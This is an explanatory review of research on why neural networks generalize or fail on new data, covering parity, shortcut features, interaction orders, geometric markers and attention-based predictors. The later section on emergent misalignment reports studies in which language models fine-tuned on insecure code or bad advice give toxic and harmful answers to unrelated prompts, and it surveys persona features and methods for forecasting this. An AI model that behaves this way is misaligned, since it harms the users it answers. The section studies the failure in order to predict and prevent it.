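How hard a rule is to learn also depends on how the network computes it. Hahn and Rofin note that recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, learn parity easily and apply it to longer strings. These networks read one bit at a time, so they only need to track whether the count so far is odd. When Hahn and Rofin had a transformer write down this running answer after each bit, the sharpness of its minimum stayed low even for strings of about 300 bits. Without those intermediate steps, sharpness rose steadily between 4 and 30 bits. Abbe and colleagues made parity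 easier to learn by changing the order of the training data. A fully connected network learned the parity of 30 bits when training began with strings that contained few −1s. Without that ordering, it failed even with 100,000 examples.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that complexity for a network can differ from complexity for people. People recognize a large ball as easily as a small one, but for the large ball a network may have to check many more pixels to confirm that they share the same color.

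### Simple patterns that fail in a new context

A simple pattern can hold throughout the training data and the ordinary test data, then fail elsewhere. Abbe and colleagues prove this for parity when training includes only strings with at most r inputs equal to −1. Some function of degree r or less always fits such data perfectly. For 15 inputs and r = 6, the lowest-degree fit has no error on test strings with six or fewer −1s, but its average squared error over all strings is more than 9 million, even though the right answers are only 1 and −1. In their experiments, a fully connected network learned less of the true parity rule as the training strings became more restricted.

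In image recognition, researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label in the available data but isn't what the label refers to. Grass is a shortcut for recognizing cows. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of cows and camels, and 95% of the cows but only 5% of the camels are on grass. A network that checks only for grass gets 95% of the training pictures and about 95% of the test pictures right. Its generalization gap is therefore close to zero, even though it gets every picture of a cow on a beach wrong.

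This rule needs only one patch of grass, just as one patch was enough for Li and Zhang's blue birds on red backgrounds, so the interaction has order 1. Abbe and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Shah and others, which found that networks may ignore complex features that predict the label and rely only on simpler ones. Such networks can perform poorly on out-of-distribution data.

The preference for low degree may explain how some of these failures arise. If the correct rule is x₁x₂ but x₂ is always 1 in training, the lowest-degree function that fits is x₁ alone. For example, a network might learn from reviews that "good" means a positive opinion. If "not" never appears before "good" in those reviews, the network can fit them without learning the more complicated rule that "not good" is negative. Test reviews from the same source wouldn't reveal the problem, but in reviews that do contain "not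 good", the higher-order pattern would be the one that generalizes.

Noise in the inputs can have a similar effect, as Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) show in *Trapped by simplicity*. For example, the label might be 1 only if two bits are both 1, with each bit having a 30% chance of being flipped before the network sees it. If the network sees two ones, the chance that both are correct is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. The best prediction from the noisy bits is therefore always 0, which is simpler than the true rule but wrong whenever both clean bits are 1.

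Peters and colleagues trained transformers on data with flipped bits and tested them on clean data. For most random functions of a few bits, the transformers made nearly the best possible predictions on noisy data but failed to learn the true function. They did learn parities of a few bits and majority votes among an odd number of bits, where the true rule is also the best one for noisy data. On majority votes with modest noise, the median transformer did better than the best of 300 LSTMs. Since researchers often use parity and majority as tests, they may overestimate how much a preference for simplicity helps. LSTMs, which have a weaker preference for simplicity, also failed to learn from noisy inputs, so weakening the preference isn't enough to solve the problem.

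Hahn and Rofin say that their results don't by themselves imply good generalization on real data. Their theory suggests that transformers generalize well to the extent that the patterns in that data have limited sensitivity. Explaining a network's success therefore requires studying the data as well as the network.

### Networks pushed toward low or high orders

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* by changing the order of the interactions a network learns and checking whether it did better on new data. Quanshi Zhang is a coauthor, so the experiments aren't an independent check on his group's claims.

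They define order differently from the group's other papers. For two parts i and j, they measure how much the effect of i changes when j becomes visible, while m other parts are also visible:

[v(S with i and j) − v(S with j)] − [v(S with i) − v(S)].

Here S is a set of m other visible parts, and the order-m interaction is the average over all such sets. An AND interaction between only i and j contributes equally at every m. An interaction that also requires two other parts contributes mostly at high m, when those parts are likely to be visible. High order means that many other parts are visible during the measurement, but the network doesn't necessarily depend on all of them.

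In ordinary networks, these interactions were strong when very few or nearly all other parts were visible and weak in between. Deng's team call this the interaction bottleneck. They found it in image, text, table and 3D-shape networks, both early in training and at the end. They attribute it to middle orders having the most varied contexts, which pull the weights in inconsistent directions. With ten parts, a pair has 70 possible contexts of size 4 but only one of size 0 and one of size 8. Some of the weakness may also come from the averaging, since effects with different signs across the 70 contexts would partly cancel even if each was strong.

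Deng and colleagues then added a penalty to the loss to change which orders the networks learned. To produce low-order networks, they penalized confident predictions based on how the scores changed as the visible share of the input rose from 70% to 100%. To produce high-order networks, they did the same for the rise from 0% to 50%. The table shows two of their four comparisons on images. The test loss is calculated as the training loss plus the gap.

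| Network and data | Type | Training loss | Loss gap | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | Low-order | 0.093 | 0.384 | 0.477 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.004 | 0.580 | 0.584 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | High-order | 0.004 | 0.761 | 0.765 |
| VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet | Low-order | 0.226 | 1.75 | 1.98 |
| VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet | Ordinary | 0.006 | 2.98 | 2.99 |
| VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet | High-order | 0.011 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

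The low-order networks had the smallest gaps and the high-order ones the largest, as the interaction account predicts. This is better evidence than a correlation because Deng's team changed the networks during training. But in closely related experiments with small networks on two tabular datasets, they found the final test accuracies "surprisingly close", even though the high-order networks fitted the training data almost perfectly and the low-order ones fitted it less well.

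Two networks with the same accuracy can have different losses because loss also depends on confidence. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 20% and chooses another class, the loss on that picture is 1.6. If it gives the correct class only 1%, the loss is 4.6, but the picture still counts as one error. Part of the difference in loss gaps may therefore reflect overconfidence on the pictures that networks get wrong. The penalties may also have affected confidence differently, because the low-order penalty involved the network's score for the complete picture, while the high-order penalty involved only pictures with at least half their parts hidden.

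High-order interactions also seemed to help networks use an object's overall shape. Deng and colleagues compared accuracy on pictures with random areas hidden and on pictures with only the edges hidden, which leaves the overall shape intact. High-order networks did much better when the shape was intact. Low-order networks did about as well or better when random areas were hidden than when only the edges were, so they seem to have relied on local details. Grass texture is also a local detail, so a low-order network might be especially prone to that shortcut, though Deng's team didn't test networks on new backgrounds. Low-order networks withstood adversarial perturbations better. On census data, one kept an accuracy of 44.65% under attack, compared with 39.33% for an ordinary network and 2.02% for a high-order one.

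These results count against treating the generalization gap as the main thing to explain. Suppose one network gets 85% of the training examples and 80% of the test examples right, while another gets 100% and 80%. Their gaps are 5 and 20 points, but they are equally accurate on new data. The first network has a smaller gap only because it did worse in training. The gap is a good measure when networks fit their training data equally well, as in the comparison of true and random labels. When an intervention changes how well they fit, researchers need to explain the test error itself.

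The same caution applies to He and colleagues' removal test, which narrowed the gap mainly by raising the training loss. Neither experiment shows that a network with fewer high-order interactions would be more accurate on new examples.

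## Which account foresees failure on new kinds of data

Engineers usually learn how a network handles a new kind of data by running it on examples. To pass the failure test, an explanation must identify the problem in advance, from familiar data alone. Chou and colleagues argue that geometric measures can already do this, while studies of internal mechanisms have not yet produced usable diagnoses.

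Chou's team take medicine as their model. Doctors made good use of antidepressants that act on serotonin for decades before anyone fully understood serotonin's role in mood, as was also the case with cholesterol. The team therefore look for markers, single numbers computed from familiar data that tend to accompany later failure. They have doubts about relying on mechanisms, because several may fit the same network, as Méloux and colleagues found, and because it is unclear how knowing a circuit would help someone choose between real models.

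### Markers for new classes

To find markers, Chou's team trained five types of network on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, the weight decay, the training algorithm and the starting weights. All the networks classified over 99% of the training pictures and between 88% and 95% of the test pictures correctly. The researchers then froze the features and trained linear probes on the 100 different classes of CIFAR-100. In some experiments they used ImageNet pictures, shrunk to the same size.

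Task-relevant dimension and utility, two quantities in the manifold-capacity formula, were among the best markers. Networks with low values of both tended to do worse on the new classes. This held across network types and training algorithms, and when the researchers measured the features of training pictures instead of test pictures. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only weakly and inconsistently related to success on new classes.

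Low-dimensional class clouds make the original classes easier to separate, but they are a bad sign for generalizing to new ones. Chou and colleagues suggest that networks with such clouds have specialized too much, so their features may lack details that new classes require. Untrained networks also generalize poorly, even though their class clouds have very high dimension, so dimension is a useful marker only for comparing networks that have learned the original task about equally well.

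### A test on 20 pretrained architectures

Chou's team then tried the markers on 20 ImageNet architectures from PyTorch, a widely used software library. PyTorch offers two sets of trained weights for each, and the newer set is always more accurate on ImageNet. If one set was clearly higher in both dimension and utility, the team predicted that it would also do better on other data; otherwise they made no prediction. They checked the predictions with linear probes on nine image collections, including flowers, food, aircraft and skin lesions.

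The predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing the set of weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time. In one RegNet model, for example, the newer weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 80.1% to 82.7% but lowered accuracy on aircraft from 41.8% to 28.0%.

Chou and colleagues write that the markers favored the older weights for 14 architectures and the newer ones for one, which would give 135 comparisons across nine collections rather than 126. However, their detailed results list 13 architectures of the first kind and one of the second, which gives 126, and the correct predictions add up to 92. The 37% probably comes from the full set of 20 architectures, where 67 of 180 comparisons is 37.22%. On the 126 comparisons, ImageNet accuracy predicts the winner about 32% of the time.

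A stronger baseline is the rule "always use the older weights", which would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, or 67%. The markers were right in only seven more, all from the one architecture for which they favored the newer weights. The newer weights may simply share some change in training that hurts transfer, and the markers may be detecting that change.

The six architectures without a prediction provide better evidence for the markers. If the 37% covers all 20 architectures, the newer weights won about half of the comparisons for these six. They won only about 28% where the markers favored the older weights. So the markers seem to have identified the cases where the newer weights were most likely to do worse.

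Task-relevant dimension and utility did poorly on the three vision transformers, with 12 correct predictions out of 27. Other geometric markers, including the participation ratio and a measure of neural collapse, gave correct predictions between 62% and 76% of the time, alone or in pairs. The evidence therefore supports a general link between heavy compression and poor transfer, rather than a special role for these two measures.

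The link also seems to be specific to new classes, since ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor of performance on corrupted pictures, though not always a reliable one. This makes sense if compression mainly discards details that the original classes don't require, because losing them shouldn't make the same classes harder to recognize in fog. The link may not extend to a cow on a beach either, since cows are a familiar class. Chou and colleagues connect low dimension with shortcuts such as relying on grass, but they didn't test changes of background. Their markers also rank whole networks and can't be used to predict which pictures a network will get wrong.

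### Predicting a rule from attention patterns

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried to predict a network's failures from its internals. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. The training strings fitted two rules equally well. One accepts any string with as many opening as closing parentheses. The other also requires proper nesting, so each closing parenthesis must match an earlier opening one.

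| String | Equal numbers | Properly nested | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Yes | Yes | Training |
|)) | No | No | Training |
| ))(( | Yes | No | Testing on unseen kinds of string |

All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the familiar kinds. On strings like the last one, some networks accepted everything, as the counting rule requires, and others rejected nearly everything, as nesting requires. A small group of networks, with one layer and no weight decay, instead accepted any string that began with an opening parenthesis. They didn't use this shortcut on familiar strings, where it would have caused many errors, so ordinary testing could not have revealed it.

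The researchers looked for signs of the nesting rule by giving each network familiar strings and checking where its attention heads attended at the end of each string. In some networks, a head separated the positions where more parentheses had closed than opened from all the others. Of the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96% mostly followed the nesting rule on the unseen strings. Of the networks that mostly followed the rule, 32% had no such head.

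Each method was fitted on some networks, and its predictions were tested on others. Its score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Information used | Other networks, similar settings | Networks with a new combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
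| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who has many networks trained with the same settings can therefore predict the rule best without examining a network's internals. Attention patterns become useful when the settings are new, which is when a warning is most valuable.

The same approach worked less well on 79 language models that turned English statements into questions, where the telltale head scored 0.76 on the same scale. The correct question for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" is "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" A model that has learned to move the first auxiliary verb would start with "Doesn't" instead.

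These heads predict the rule, but they don't always help the network apply it. When the researchers forced all heads to spread their attention evenly, networks with one type of nesting head followed the rule less closely, as expected. Networks with another type followed it more closely, so those heads had been hindering the rule they predicted. In the language models, disabling the heads had almost no effect. The attention patterns are therefore more like Chou's medical markers than like a circuit such as the one for modular addition.

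The attention method has one clear advantage over the geometric markers in that it predicts particular mistakes. For example, a network that has only learned to count will wrongly accept every string with equal numbers in the wrong order. But these predictions require knowing both candidate rules beforehand, and Li, Kaufmann and colleagues note that researchers rarely do outside such artificial tasks.

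Causal knowledge may matter more for predicting individual answers. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests ways to predict whether language models will answer correctly in tasks such as recalling facts and following instructions. One method checks whether the variables that a mechanism needs are present inside the model, and another uses the values of those variables. On unfamiliar kinds of data, both did better than methods using features without a known causal role. This is compatible with the results on parentheses, because a side effect of learning a rule can show which rule a network has learned, while predicting a particular error may require knowing whether the mechanism worked on that input.

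### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, a language model that learns bad behavior on one narrow task also behaves badly on unrelated ones. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts how Jan Betley and others discovered this in 2025. They fine-tuned language models (trained finished models a little further) on computer code with security holes. The models then gave toxic and harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational material.

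*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) counts bad behavior as an instance of the effect only if it appears on prompts outside the training topic, its content also lies outside that topic, and it is not merely a loss of ability. Models with the same overall rate of misalignment can still misbehave in different ways, so a single score omits part of what an explanation should predict.

The first explanation was geometric. Anna Soligo and others found a direction in activation space by subtracting a model's average activations on good answers from its average activations on bad ones. Models fine-tuned on different bad advice had nearly the same direction, and removing it reduced their misbehavior. This suggested that all such models become misaligned in the same way.

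Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the direction is less general. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In one language model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical direction from the model trained on bad medical advice lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.3%.

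Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for more specific causes in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained model that describes activations as combinations of a few features from a large set, here 2.1 million. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice and found ten features that strongly controlled the misbehavior. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better.

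One proposal is that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with their other habits. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation, roleplay and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions in every model it examined. But most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to alignment.

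Li, Dai and colleagues dispute the persona account. In their fine-tuned models, misbehavior was strongest on prompts whose activations resembled those of the training prompts. Models that were simply told to act evil didn't show this pattern consistently. This is good evidence against a complete change of character, but it doesn't rule out a persona that some prompts bring out more than others. Such a persona would also fit the finding that adding or removing the feature changes behavior.

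Neither account yet explains why training on bad medical advice doesn't teach the model only that narrow habit. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Soligo and others, who compared this narrow solution with the broad one, in which the model also behaves badly elsewhere. They measured efficiency and stability and found the broad solution much easier to reach. This recalls Varma and colleagues' explanation of grokking, in which training favors the more efficient circuit. Here the more efficient solution generalizes well in the technical sense, but the behavior it generalizes is unwanted. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried several learning schedules, and none fitted the bad advice equally well while leaving the model clearly better behaved elsewhere.

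*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers a reason why the broad solution is easy. Fine-tuning has less to learn if it only has to strengthen persona directions that are already present. The paper extracts a set of these directions before any misaligned model exists, then tests their role by intervention.

Work on components is at an earlier stage. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned one small language model separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked attention heads by how far each pushed the model toward its misaligned direction. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three versions. They then replaced the outputs of each version's top five heads with those from the original model.

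| Bad advice used in training | Misaligned answers before | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly contribute, although the test used only nine prompts and all three versions started from the same weights. We still don't know what the heads compute, so the result doesn't yet give an algorithm that explains why the behavior spreads.

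Geometry has contributed most to this topic so far, because researchers could measure and change directions in activation space. The persona features are directions too, but their meaning and causal role also make them part of an account of the model's internal logic.

### Whether anyone could have known beforehand

Researchers found the original effect by accident and explained it afterwards. Since then, they have tried to get warnings before fine-tuning, during it, and after it but before the misbehavior appears.

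The toxic persona feature belongs to the last group. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in different proportions. Misbehavior appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the feature was already more active at 5% bad examples, when the misalignment score was still zero. The feature's activity was an early warning about the training data, because the score rose as the share of bad examples grew. However, the researchers had selected the feature by studying models they knew to be misaligned, and they acknowledge that finding an unknown problem would be harder.

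Simpler checks during fine-tuning may also help. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. The models usually learned the intended task before they began to misbehave, so stopping early mostly avoided the problem. Stopping early requires testing the model's behavior during training, but no knowledge of its internals.

Li, Dai and colleagues came closer to making a prediction before fine-tuning. They ran the original model on the training prompts, averaged the activations, and measured how far 822 other prompts lay from that average. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the average tended to produce worse answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. The correlation uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and the best layer for each model, so predictions for single prompts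 would be less accurate. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues explained 20–50% of the variation between individual questions using activations from before fine-tuning, but they fitted their predictor to scores from after fine-tuning.

The distances depend only on the prompts, so they can't show whether a model will become misaligned. A set of medical questions would give the same distances whether the training answers were good or bad. The method predicts only where misbehavior will appear if it does, and adding a few random tokens to a prompt could still change the behavior in ways that distance didn't predict.

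*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) predicted whether misalignment would occur by having a language model read the training data. The language model rated how consistently the examples pushed toward a given kind of misbehavior and how broadly they encouraged misbehavior. A simple statistical model combined these ratings with how common each failure was and how the model being trained behaved before fine-tuning. On stronger models and datasets not used to build the method, it ranked a case where the failure emerged above one where it didn't with probability 0.80. Leading language models asked directly for a forecast scored 0.48 to 0.65 on the same measure.

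The method from Chen, Lee and colleagues gives the clearest warning before training, and it uses neither feature geometry nor circuits. The persona research helped indirectly by leading them to measure how broadly the data encouraged misbehavior. Nobody has yet compared their method with geometric predictors on the same cases. The method predicts answers to multiple-choice questions, but removing the examples it flagged brought no clear benefit in open-ended conversations.

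All these methods may depend on details that have little to do with misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to fix misaligned models almost at once largely because the answers differed in length. When the lengths were matched, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. It also found only limited evidence for stable internal signs of misalignment, so a marker that works on one dataset needs testing on others.

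### Algorithms that work by moving along a curve

Geometry and internal logic sometimes describe the same mechanism. In modular addition, the network places numbers on circles and adds their angles, so the circles are part of the algorithm. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a more complex example, in which the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text.

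Suppose each line holds 40 characters and the current one already has 34. Six are left, so an eight-letter word must go on the next line. This is easy for a person who can see the page, but the model receives tokens of varying length and has to work out the count. It does so in three steps:

1. It adds up the lengths of the tokens and represents the total as a position on a curve in a space of few dimensions. Nearby counts have nearby positions.
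2. Attention heads twist this curve to compare the count with the width of the line, which gives an estimate of the space left.
3. The model represents the space left and the length of the next word in perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can then separate words that fit from words that don't.

The last step can be drawn on a graph with the space left on one axis and the length of the word on the other. The boundary is the diagonal where the two are equal, and the example above, at 6 and 8, lies on the side where a new line is needed.

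A participation ratio would show roughly how many directions the curve occupies, but not that the model uses the curve to count. Naming the attention heads without describing the curve would omit what the heads do to it. Studying features one at a time can also mislead. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found cases where automatic descriptions failed for features whose activity rises and falls along a line of text. It also found that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it breaks lines.

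Gurnee and colleagues confirmed their account by intervening on the model, then used it to find failures. They constructed "visual illusions", character sequences that draw the counting heads' attention and disrupt the model's estimate. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues cite this as a case where researchers found a specific failure by inspecting attention patterns. Unlike a marker that ranks whole networks, the mechanism could be used to identify particular inputs that would cause mistakes.
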